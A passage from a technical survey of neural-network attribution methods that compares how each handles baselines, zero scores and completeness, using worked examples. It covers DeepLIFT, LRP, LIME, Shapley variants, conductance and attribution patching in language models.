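In Network 1, the first feature adds 3 to the input of the final ReLU and the second subtracts 1. That input rises from −1 to 1, but the output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions. Network 2 applies the −1 inside the first feature's own ReLU, so that feature adds only 2 to the input of the final ReLU. The final ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so DeepLIFT does not halve the contributions.

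Sundararajan and colleagues say this happens because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not in general for finite differences. Their formula for this is misleading, because in a single chain of neurons the intermediate differences cancel and the rule holds. The rule fails when several signals meet at a neuron, as they do here.

The third row shows the LRP scores from their paper. With the bias in the denominator, LRP equals gradient times input on both networks, so this example is not evidence against it. However, LRP can give different scores to equivalent networks that use other activations. A sigmoid of x1 is the same function as 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(x1/2), but at x1 = 2 the ε-rule gives x1 a score of 0.88 in the sigmoid version and 0.38 in the tanh version, where the other 0.5 goes to the bias.

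One of Sarpong and Commey's tables lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation invariant, but the second row contradicts this. A method can violate implementation invariance and still meet the zero requirement. DeepLIFT returns zeros on both networks when the explicand is (0, 0).

### LIME

LIME fits a linear model to the explained model's outputs on many altered copies of the input, and uses the linear model's coefficients as scores. Whether LIME has a baseline depends on how it alters the input to make those copies.

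One version of LIME switches features on (explicand value) and off (baseline value). If the explicand equals the baseline, every copy is the same input and every output is F(x'). A linear model with zero coefficients and an intercept of F(x') fits these outputs perfectly. The scores are therefore zero, provided that the on/off patterns vary enough to determine the coefficients or the fit penalizes nonzero coefficients, as LIME's usually does. For images, LIME takes the replacement colour from the picture itself, so a single-colour picture is its own baseline and every patch scores zero.

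The feature-wise version is less secure. Let F = x1x2x3, with baseline (1, 0, 0) and explicand (1, 1, 1), so the first feature has not changed. There are eight combinations of on and off, and the output is 1 if the second and third features are both on, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary least-squares fit gives these scores:

| Combinations in the fit | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
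| All eight | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All except the one with every feature off | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |

The linear model cannot represent the interaction between the second and third features. When one combination is missing from the fit, the switches are no longer independent, and the first feature's coefficient absorbs some of the error. Unequal weights can have the same effect. If the fit includes all combinations and uses the weights that make LIME reproduce Baseline Shapley, an unchanged feature scores zero and completeness holds.

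In the cube with baseline (0, 0), equal weights on all four combinations give 170 and 46, the same as Baseline Shapley. Leaving out the combination with both features off gives 215 and 91, the same as single-feature replacement.

Another version of LIME samples points near the explicand and fits a linear model to the feature values themselves. It has no baseline, and its coefficients are slopes. If the points are sampled by adding independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature of (5, 1), and are weighted equally, the coefficients for both features approach 114 as the sample grows. Moving the baseline to (5, 1) doesn't change these coefficients, so the method fails the requirement for the same reason as the gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the sampled region may also lie entirely inside a flat region, in which case every score is zero, as with the gradient,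 however much the output differs from its value at a baseline.

### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

With the same noise, SmoothGrad's averaged gradient is also 114 for each feature of the cube, and it fails for the same reason. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Some versions of SmoothGrad average the absolute values instead, so positive and negative slopes don't cancel. For F = x1² at x1 = 0, the signed average is zero but the average of the absolute values is not.

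Grad-CAM produces a coarse map of the image regions that support a class. It takes the feature maps from a late layer of an image network (grids that record where the layer detects various patterns), weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and adds them up. It then sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM uses no baseline image, so a picture's map stays the same when that picture is also the baseline.

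Deng and colleagues find that Grad-CAM has an implied baseline inside the network, the state in which every feature map averages zero. Before negative values are removed, Grad-CAM's score for each map is a first-order estimate of the change from that state. A black image may not produce this state, because biases can activate the maps even when every pixel is zero.

### What the unifying accounts say about the baseline

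Deng and colleagues treat attribution as dividing the difference in output between explicand and baseline according to each feature's own difference. They expand the model as a Taylor series around the explicand, which turns the difference into a sum of products of the features' differences, and show which terms each of fourteen methods assigns to which feature. For the cube with baseline (0, 0), the terms are as follows. (The paper subtracts the explicand from the baseline, so the signs here are the reverse of its own.)

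| Terms | First feature alone | Second feature alone | Both features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 540 | 108 | 0 | 648 |
| Second order | −450 | −18 | −180 | −648 |
| Third order | 125 | 1 | 90 | 216 |
| Total | 215 | 91 | −90 | 216 |

Gradient times input keeps only the first row. Single-feature replacement keeps all the terms that involve only one feature (215 and 91) and omits the −90 that involves both. Adding half of the −90 to each feature's score gives the Baseline Shapley scores. Splitting the joint terms between the features in proportion to their exponents gives the Integrated Gradients scores.

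Under Deng and colleagues' rule for a correct division, a feature receives all the terms that involve it alone, a share of the joint terms that include it, and nothing else. Each of these terms has the feature's difference from the baseline as a factor, so an unchanged feature scores zero. The rule therefore implies the feature-wise requirement without stating it explicitly. The framework covers only methods that analyse a difference in output, and Deng and colleagues exclude the gradient and SmoothGrad as local methods. Ancona and colleagues also distinguish local methods, which describe small changes around the explicand, from global ones, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline.

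Sarpong and Commey go further and hold that every additive attribution method needs a reference point, whether or not its users state one. This fits gradient times input and LRP, which have an implied reference of zero. It does not apply to the plain gradient, because its scores are not meant to add up to a difference in model output. Their survey lists the feature-wise requirement as an axiom called "missingness", using the term more strictly than Lundberg and Lee do, but omits it from the table that compares methods by axiom.

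In the comparison below, "at zero" means that the method is sure to meet the zero-at-baseline requirement only when the baseline is zero. Completeness for those methods is also relative to zero.

| Method | Baseline | Whole-vector zero | Feature-wise zero | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | No | No | No |
| SmoothGrad | None | No | No | No |
| LIME, sampling near the explicand | None | No | No | No |
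| Grad-CAM | None for the input; zero feature maps implied | No | No | No |
| Gradient times input | Zero, implied | At zero | At zero | Linear models; ReLU networks without biases |
| LRP, ε-rule | Zero, implied at every neuron | At zero | At zero | Networks without biases whose activations satisfy f(0) = 0 |
| Gradient times difference | Chosen by the user | Yes | Yes | Linear models |
| Single-feature replacement | Chosen by the user | Yes | Yes | Models without interactions |
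| LIME, switching features on and off | Chosen by the user or taken from the explicand | Yes | Depends on sampling and weights | Depends on sampling and weights |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Chosen by the user | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the network multiplies signals |
| Integrated Gradients | Chosen by the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline Shapley | Chosen by the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |

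## Replacing the single baseline with a distribution

Averaging an attribution over many reference inputs makes it depend less on any one of them, but the zero-at-baseline requirement then has to be reinterpreted, because an explicand equal to the average reference can have nonzero scores. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley still satisfy a weaker property, that each feature's scores average to zero over explicands drawn from the same distribution as the references. Another family of Shapley values has no baseline input and can give nonzero scores even to features that the model never uses.

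### Expected gradients and random-baseline Shapley

A single baseline is often hard to justify, as in the example of the blackbird compared with a black image. In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) explain models of brain scans, for which an all-zero baseline is not neutral because a resting brain is rarely inactive everywhere. They draw baselines from the dataset and average the scores. Deng and colleagues note that almost any attribution method can be averaged this way, which makes one baseline less likely to dominate the result.

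Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, apply the idea to Integrated Gradients and call the result expected gradients. For references drawn from a distribution D, the score of feature i is

EGi(x, D, F) = E[(xi − xi') · ∂F/∂xi(x' + t(x − x'))], with x' drawn from D and t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

To estimate the attribution averaged over references, one draws a reference and a value of t, computes the gradient at that point on the line from the reference to the input, multiplies it by xi − xi', and averages over many draws. This takes much less computation than a full integral for each reference. Erion and colleagues needed a faster method because they computed attributions during training, to penalize models with undesirable ones. One random reference per input at each training step was enough, since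 the noise averages out over many steps.

Expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks built from synthetic data with correlated features, though usually by only about 2 percent. The significance test treats the 18 results as independent, but the benchmarks are variations on a few measures, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00007 suggests.

Random-baseline Shapley, as Sundararajan and Najmi call it, is the average Baseline Shapley score over references drawn from D. Equivalently, it is the Shapley value of a game in which a set S of features is worth

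v(S) = E[F(xS; x'N\S)], with x' drawn from D

When a distribution replaces the single baseline, the features in S keep their explicand values and the rest take the values of a random reference. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest this approach for cases where no single baseline is compelling.

Drawing whole records as references can give different scores from drawing each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example F = x1x2, where half the records are (0, 0), half are (1, 1), and the input being explained is (1, 1). With whole records, the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to explain, and each feature scores 0.25. With separate draws, the references also include (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the average output falls to 0.25 and each feature scores 0.375.

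Completeness holds for both methods, but with a different total. The scores relative to each reference add up to F(x) − F(x'), so the averaged scores add up to

A1 + A2 + … + An = F(x) − E[F(X')]

where X' is a random reference. The last term is the average output over the references, which generally differs from the output at the average reference.

### The score at the average reference

Suppose F = x², the references are −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the explicand is 0. The output is 0 at the explicand and 1 at both references, so the score is −1 relative to each reference and −1 on average, even though the explicand equals the average reference.

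Any complete method would give this nonzero score, not just expected gradients and random-baseline Shapley. With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score at F(0) − E[F(X')] = −1. The same problem arises with a common choice of references described by Deng and colleagues, which adds normal noise to the explicand. The explicand is then always the average reference, yet for F = x² and noise with variance σ², its score is −σ² whatever the value of x.

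Linear models are an exception. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a feature's score as its coefficient times the distance of its value from its mean, so when every feature of an explicand is at its mean, every score is zero. A user who has only worked with linear models could easily mistake this for a general rule.

An explicand that is itself one of the references can still get a nonzero score. For F = x with references −1 and 1, the explicand 1 scores 2 relative to −1 and 0 relative to itself, for an average of 1. The explicand 0 differs from both references, but its scores of 1 and −1 average to zero. A zero average can therefore result from positive and negative scores cancelling. Merrick and Taly compute the scores relative to each sampled reference before summarizing them, which makes such cancellation visible.

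Two weaker statements carry over from the single-baseline case. If every reference equals the explicand, all scores are zero. If a feature has the same value in the explicand and in every reference, that feature scores zero, because it scores zero relative to each reference. In the blackbird example, a black pixel is guaranteed to score zero only if it is also black in every reference image.

### Why the scores average to zero

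Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both change sign when the explicand and the baseline trade places:

A(x', x, F) = −A(x, x', F)

For Integrated Gradients, swapping the input and the baseline negates the factor xi − xi'. The straight line between them contains the same points in both directions, so the average partial derivative along it stays the same. (In the integral, this amounts to replacing t with 1 − t.) Therefore, only the sign of the score changes.

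Baseline Shapley averages each feature's effect on the output over all orders of switching the features from x' to x. Switching them back in the reverse order passes through the same mixed inputs, so each feature changes the output by the same amount with the opposite sign. Every order has one reverse, so swapping x and x' flips the sign of each feature's score.

Now draw an explicand X and a reference X' independently from D. Exchanging them does not alter their joint distribution, so

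E[A(X, X', F)] = E[A(X', X, F)] = −E[A(X, X', F)]

Each feature's average score equals its own negative, so it is zero if it is finite. Completeness alone implies only that the sum of all the features' scores averages to zero.

We can check this with the cube F = (x1 + x2)³. The references are (0, 0), (5, 0) and (5, 1), with equal probability, and we explain each in turn. The average output is 113.7, and the expected gradients scores are as follows.

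| Explicand | F(x) minus average output | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −113.7 | −101.7 | −12.0 |
| (5, 0) | 11.3 | 41.7 | −30.3 |
| (5, 1) | 102.3 | 60.0 | 42.3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No row contains a zero score, although every explicand is also a reference, but each column averages to zero.

The sign change is stronger than the zero-at-baseline requirement. Setting x = x' gives A(x, x, F) = −A(x, x, F), so every score must be zero. The converse is false. A method that always moves the first feature before the second has monotone paths, so it meets even the feature-wise requirement, but its scores don't always change sign when the path is reversed. For F = x1x2, it gives the two features scores of 0 and 1 on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and −1 and 0 on the way back. If the explicand and the reference are each equally likely to be either point, the average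 scores are −0.25 and 0.25.

The cancellation also requires the inputs being explained and the references to come from the same distribution. If a lender compares declined applicants with approved ones, the scores for late payments may well be positive on average, and that average is informative.

When the baselines and the explained inputs have the same distribution, the average signed score is zero for every feature, so it can't measure a feature's overall importance. Erion et al. and Chen, Janizek et al. average the absolute values of the scores instead. Lelièvre and Chen multiply each score by the true outcome minus its mean, average over the dataset, and divide by the product of the standard deviations of the predictions and the outcomes. The results add up to the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so each feature gets a signed share of the model's accuracy.

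### Axioms for a distribution of baselines

Lundstrom and colleagues restate the usual axioms for methods that take a distribution instead of a single baseline. Implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance need no real change. Four others do:

- Sensitivity(a): if the references differ from the explicand in only one feature, and their average output differs from F(x), that feature's score is not zero.
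- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − E[F(X')].
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, the two have equal values in the explicand, and they are exchangeable in the references, they receive equal scores. (Exchangeable means that swapping their values leaves the distribution of references unchanged.)
- Non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls on the way from any possible reference to the explicand, no score is negative.

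Expected gradients satisfies all of these. The symmetry axiom needs its condition on the references, as an example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows. Let F = x1 + x2 with explicand (2, 2), where each feature of a reference is independently either 1 or 2. If the first feature is 2 in half of the references and the second is 2 in 90 percent of them, the scores are 0.5 and 0.1. The scores differ even though F is symmetric in the two features, because a value of 2 is more unusual for the first.

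Lundstrom and colleagues don't include a zero requirement in their list, but linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity imply that a feature scores zero if it has the same value in the explicand and in every reference. This holds at least for models with bounded slopes and methods that can handle kinks. The proof for a single baseline, which adds a steep linear term to the model, needs only one change. Because references can lie on both sides of the explicand, the added term for each other feature j becomes −c|yj − xj|, where yj is the value that the model receives, xj is the value in the explicand and c is large. This term rises as yj approaches xj from either side, so the total output never falls on the way from any reference to the explicand.

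### Shapley values built on conditional expectations

Another approach asks what one would predict from knowing only some of the explicand's features. The value of a set S is the average output over inputs that share the explicand's values for those features:

v(S) = E[F(X) | XS = xS]

The Shapley value of this game depends on an explicand, a model and a data distribution, but not on a baseline, so neither version of the zero-at-baseline requirement can be stated for it. The scores still add up to F(x) minus the average output. They are called conditional or observational Shapley values, while random-baseline scores are called marginal or interventional Shapley values.

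Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional scores violate the dummy axiom. Let F = x2², so the model never uses the first feature. Nearly all the data consist of (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, with a very rare third record, (5, 5), which is the explicand. The average output is close to 2.5 and the explicand's output is 25, which leaves 22.5 to explain. Learning that either feature is 5 identifies the record as (5, 5) and raises the expected output to 25. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets 22.5 and the other gets nothing, so each scores 11.25 on average. Random-baseline Shapley gives 0 to the first feature and 22.5 to the second.

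The same happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The fitting method, Lasso, set the coefficients to zero for all but three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven still received nonzero conditional scores, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor who sees a nonzero score for a feature the model was supposed to ignore might wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

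Raising a feature can also lower its conditional score even when the output rises with that feature. In another of their examples, F = 100x1 + x2 and the data consist of three equally common records. The scores are as follows.

| Explicand | Output | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 16.6 | 16.1 |
| (1, 1) | 101 | 41.6 | −7.9 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −58.2 | −8.2 |

From the first row to the second, the second feature rises from 0 to 1 and the output rises by 1, but that feature's score falls from 16.1 to −7.9. In these data, the second feature is 0 only when the first is 1, so a value of 0 indicates a high output.

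Each column again sums to zero, though for a different reason than before. For every set S, the average of E[F(X) | XS = xS] over all explicands equals the overall average output, so adding a feature to a set makes no difference on average. Conditional scores therefore always average to zero over the data.

Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional scores violate linearity, but their example changes which features are in the game. They explain x2² with only the second feature, which scores 22.5, and x1 with only the first, but explain the sum with both. If both features are in the game throughout, each scores 11.25 for x2², 2 for x1 and 13.25 for the sum, as linearity requires.

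In practice, the conditional averages are usually unknown and have to be estimated. The obvious estimate uses the training records that match the explicand on the features in S. If none of the explicand's values occurs in any other record, the only match is the explicand itself, and all features receive equal scores regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. Averaging over similar records instead of exact matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the records have to be. Researchers are still working on better estimates, for example in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

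### The case for conditioning

Supporters of conditional scores object that random-baseline Shapley, like Baseline Shapley, mixes values from different inputs into combinations that may never occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that this mixing is justified only if the features are independent. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. The Shapley scores for a real photograph of a dog may then mostly reflect how the classifier handles black pixels. The paper also cites an experiment by Slack and colleagues, who manipulated such scores by changing a model's behavior only on unrealistic inputs.

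Chen and colleagues defend conditioning for a different reason, that it describes both the data and the model. They simulated a drug's effect as the sum of 40 genes plus noise, using real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients, and fitted a Lasso model. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by random-baseline scores. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditioning returns some credit to the dropped genes, so violating dummy is an advantage for this purpose. They also found that an elastic net model spreads credit over correlated genes by itself, so changing the model is another solution.

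In a second case, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from health survey data on 25,535 people, using a linear model that did not include body mass index as an input. Conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with features in the model, such as waist circumference. They suggest using this to detect whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out. Sundararajan and Najmi warn about the same behaviour. Such a score is evidence that the feature is related to the model's inputs, not that the model uses it.

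Chen and colleagues favour random-baseline scores for explaining a bank's decision to a rejected applicant. They fitted a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's features to the average values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they ranked features by random-baseline scores than by conditional scores. This was almost guaranteed, because the model's log odds are linear and a feature's random-baseline score is exactly how much they fall when that feature is set to its average. The experiment still shows that applicants who follow conditional scores can make changes that have no effect on the model's prediction.

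Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject conditioning on causal grounds. Measuring a feature's effect on the output requires setting its value, because observing the value also gives information about other features. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, criticize both conditioning and setting values. They still set values, but evaluate the model only on realistic inputs.

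Neither approach is the agreed default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use the marginal version by default. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), participating analysts rated a third version the clearest, although it draws each absent feature separately and so produces the least realistic inputs.

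### When the two approaches agree

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that conditional and random-baseline scores are equal when the features are independent. In that case, the remaining features have the same distribution in inputs that match the explicand on S as in the references. Every set therefore has the same value in both games, and the conditional scores satisfy dummy.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of correlation with F = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 and explicand (1, 1, 1), where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, the random-baseline and conditional approaches both give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have correlation ρ, the random-baseline scores stay the same, but the conditional scores become 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the conditional scores of the second and third features both approach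 2.5, although the third feature's coefficient is 50 percent larger than the second's.

Independence between features is sufficient for the two approaches to agree, but not necessary, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they say that the approaches differ in all other cases. For example, if the model is F = x1 and only the second and third features are correlated with each other, both approaches still attribute the whole difference to the first feature.

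Sundararajan and Najmi point out that conditional scores can approximate even Baseline Shapley, given a suitably constructed distribution. In one such distribution, each feature independently takes its explicand value with a tiny probability and its baseline value otherwise. Given the explicand values of the features in S, the others almost certainly have their baseline values, so v(S) is close to F(xS; x'N\S). If the explicand equals the baseline, this distribution contains only one input, so every score is zero.

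## Attributing to units inside a network

The methods so far attribute a prediction to a model's inputs. Researchers who study how a network works often want to score its internal units, such as neurons, attention heads or learned features. They run the network on two inputs and compare the units' values, called activations. Integrated Gradients extends to a hidden layer in two ways, and only one of them always gives a score of zero to a unit with the same activation in both runs.

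### Two ways to score a layer

Lundstrom and colleagues split the network at the chosen layer and write F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the layer's activations from the input and G computes the output from those activations. They then treat G as the model, H(x) as the explicand and H(x') as the baseline.

Because both sets of activations come from running the network on actual inputs, x and the baseline x', a complete method divides the same total, F(x) − F(x'), at every layer. Choosing a separate baseline for each layer, such as its average activations, can make the total differ between layers, because average activations in one layer do not generally produce average activations in the next.

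The first way is to apply Integrated Gradients directly to G, along the straight line from H(x') to H(x). As with input features, a unit with the same value at both endpoints gets zero attribution.

The second is conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define as the part of the inputs' Integrated Gradients scores that flows through a unit. The input moves along its own straight line, x' + t(x − x'), and the activations follow whatever curve results. The original formula sums over all the inputs and was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to simplify it. For unit j, with activation Hj, it becomes

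Condj = ∫ ∂G/∂Hj · (dHj/dt) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Conductance is therefore a path method in the layer, and its path is the curve the activations follow. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this path may not be monotone.

### A unit that rises and falls

Suppose a single input x goes from 0 to 1, and the layer has two units, H1 = 4x(1 − x) and H2 = x, with output H1·H2. H1 rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then returns to 0. Conductance divides the changes in output between the two units as follows.

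| Part of the input's line | First unit | Second unit | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1/2 | +1/6 | +1/3 | +1/2 |
| From 1/2 to 1 | −5/6 | +1/3 | −1/2 |
| Total | −2/3 | +2/3 | 0 |

The first unit's score drops more while the unit's value falls than it grew while the value rose, because the second unit, which multiplies the first, is larger by then. On the straight line in the layer from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the first unit and the output both stay at 0, so Integrated Gradients gives both units a score of zero.

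If the explicand and baseline inputs are the same, the activations don't change and every conductance is zero, so conductance meets the whole-vector requirement. It fails the feature-wise requirement because the first unit's activation is 0 at both the baseline and the explicand, but its conductance is −2/3.

Even the whole-vector result depends on comparing inputs rather than activations, because conductance may give nonzero scores when two different inputs produce identical activations in a layer. If the second unit is changed to H2 = 15x²(1 − x), for example, both units are 0 at both ends, but their scores are −1 and +1. The activations trace a closed loop, which has the same effect as the loop around the unit square.

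In the first hidden layer of an ordinary ReLU network, a unit with the same activation at both ends of a straight line is constant along it. Each unit there applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs, and that sum never switches between rising and falling along the line. Deeper units can rise and then fall, so they can have the same activation at both ends without staying constant.

Approximating the integral with too few steps can also hide the effect. Shrikumar and colleagues multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step. In the two-unit example, the first unit's score is 0 with one step, −1/2 with two and −5/8 with four.

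### Whether the nonzero score is a fault

The argument for conductance is that it accounts for how the input's effect reached the output. For any input feature, the amounts that flow through the units of a layer add up to that feature's Integrated Gradients score. Without the first unit's −2/3, they would no longer add up. The straight line in the layer, by contrast, can pass through activations that no input produces. In the example, its midpoint is (0, 1/2), but an input that sets the second unit to 1/2 sets the first to 1.

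Dhamdhere and colleagues show that a unit scores zero if varying the inputs never changes its value. This guarantee is weaker than the feature-wise property, which they do not claim, and it does not apply to the first unit, whose value does vary.

The argument against this score is that the first unit already has its baseline activation, so setting it to that activation would change nothing. The score of −2/3 therefore does not measure the effect of the unit's difference between the two runs. With several inputs, the size of such a score also depends on the path the inputs take, and a straight line is only one possible path.

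Conductance is therefore suitable for tracing how input attributions pass through a network, but a user who wants to know what would happen if a unit took its baseline value should substitute that value or use a method that gives unchanged units zero. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this kind of substitution on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 10 percent of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance, 255.3 for gradient times difference, and 145.7 for DeepLIFT with its default settings. The test could not reveal the problem with unchanged units, because it selected the neurons that had changed most.

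### Early ablation and pruning experiments

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with internal influence, an earlier measure that averages a unit's gradient along the input's path without multiplying by any change in activation. Internal influence fails even the whole-vector requirement because, when the input equals the baseline, it reduces to the plain gradient, which need not be zero. It can also have the wrong sign. If a unit computes −x and the output equals the unit's value, moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the unit's internal influence is +1.

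In their test on 100 photographs, switching off filters in order of conductance, highest first, changed an image network's prediction after 3.7 filters on average. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the photographs. The widely used code library Captum offers both measures, as described in its *Layer Attribution* documentation, so a user who needs zeros at the baseline has to choose conductance.

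Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance in 2022 by pruning neurons (setting them to zero) in ResNet-152, an image classifier. Using a black image as the baseline, they ranked the neurons in a layer by average conductance for the correct label over the training images. They then pruned the neurons in order of rank and measured accuracy on test images.

- In a convolutional layer, pruning the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy. Pruning the lowest-ranked first generally preserved it better than random pruning did.
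- In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. The researchers suggest that importance is spread evenly there, since the network has to distinguish 1,000 categories.
- When they ranked neurons by conductance for pictures of lemons only, pruning from the top quickly reduced accuracy on lemons in both layers. Pruning from the bottom of the convolutional layer made the network very accurate on lemons, while its accuracy on the median category fell below the level for random pruning.

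Another experiment used a picture of two traffic lights. The researchers ranked the neurons using only the attribution that flowed from the pixels around the right-hand light, then pruned the top 1 percent. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the input attributions moved to the left-hand light. Pruning by ordinary conductance lowered confidence to 0.939 and scattered the attributions.

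These results support using conductance to find important neurons. They do not settle whether an unchanged unit should score zero, because pruning sets a neuron to zero rather than to its activation on the black image.

### Comparing two prompts in a language model

Recent work on language models often uses a second prompt as the baseline. To study subject-verb agreement, for example, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compares "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". The measured output is how strongly the model prefers verbs such as "are" to verbs such as "is". The explicand is the model's activations on the first prompt, and the baseline is its activations on the second.

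Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and records the change in output. This is single-feature replacement inside the network. It requires a separate run for each component or connection, and even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its components.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient calculation:

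estimated effect = (a' − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here M is the measured output, a is the component's activation on the first prompt and a' is its activation on the second. This is gradient times difference with the sign reversed, because it estimates the effect of moving towards the baseline. Its estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an R² of 0.27 between estimated and exact effects.

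The error comes from curvature, as the cube shows when s = x1 + x2 is treated as a hidden unit with output s³. Suppose s is 6 in the explicand and 5 in the baseline. The gradient at 6 is 108, so the estimated effect is −108, while the true effect is 125 − 216 = −91. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add half the second derivative times the squared change, which is 18 here and brings the estimate to −90. They find that most of the error comes from the network after the component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. Applying their correction in five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. Every term in the correction contains the change in activation, so an unchanged component still scores zero.

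A related problem is that the gradient on the first prompt may be near zero even though a component matters. To address this, Hanna and colleagues use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores the connections between components. EAP-IG averages the gradient over points on the line between the two prompts' embeddings (the vectors that represent the words), then multiplies this average by the total difference in activation.

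Despite its name, EAP-IG is neither conductance nor Integrated Gradients applied to a layer. Its rule gives a third answer in the two-unit example, where the output is the same at both ends. (Scores here use the usual sign, explicand minus baseline.)

| Rule | First unit | Second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients on the layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG's rule | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
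| Internal influence | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

EAP-IG assigns zero to a unit whose activation is the same at the baseline and the input, but it does not satisfy completeness. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, instead of multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step.

### What the two-prompt methods found

Researchers mostly use these scores to find circuits, small sets of components and connections that are enough to perform a task. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the second prompt. Hanna and colleagues tested six tasks on GPT-2 small and found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching on all of them. The plain method's circuits for subject–verb agreement failed completely until they contained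 1,000 connections.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, compared three kinds of baseline activation: activations from a second prompt, average activations, and values optimised to harm the model's performance as little as possible. The second prompt generally gave the best circuits. On one GPT-2 task, using plain edge attribution patching, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's was 0.03 with the second prompt, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimised values.

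Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the second prompt, because the evaluation also filled in activations from it. In a model they trained to contain a known circuit, the second prompt instead scored lowest. Plain edge attribution patching scored 0.73 with the second prompt, 0.78 with averages and 0.77 with optimised values, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the circuit's connections. The advantage of a second prompt may therefore be smaller than the main results suggest.

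EAP-IG performed best on average in the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a later competition on the same benchmark.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their preferred method, RelP, multiplies each neuron's difference in activation by a gradient computed after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement.

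They also scored neurons without a second prompt, using zero as every neuron's baseline activation. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, this method identified a group of neurons associated with Texas. Suppressing the group made the model name the capitals of other states.

### Whether identical prompts give zero scores

If the two prompts are identical, every difference in activation is zero, so attribution patching, Zhang and Wang's correction, EAP-IG and the two-prompt version of RelP all return zeros. The test does not apply with a zero baseline, because the explicand equals that baseline only if every activation is zero.

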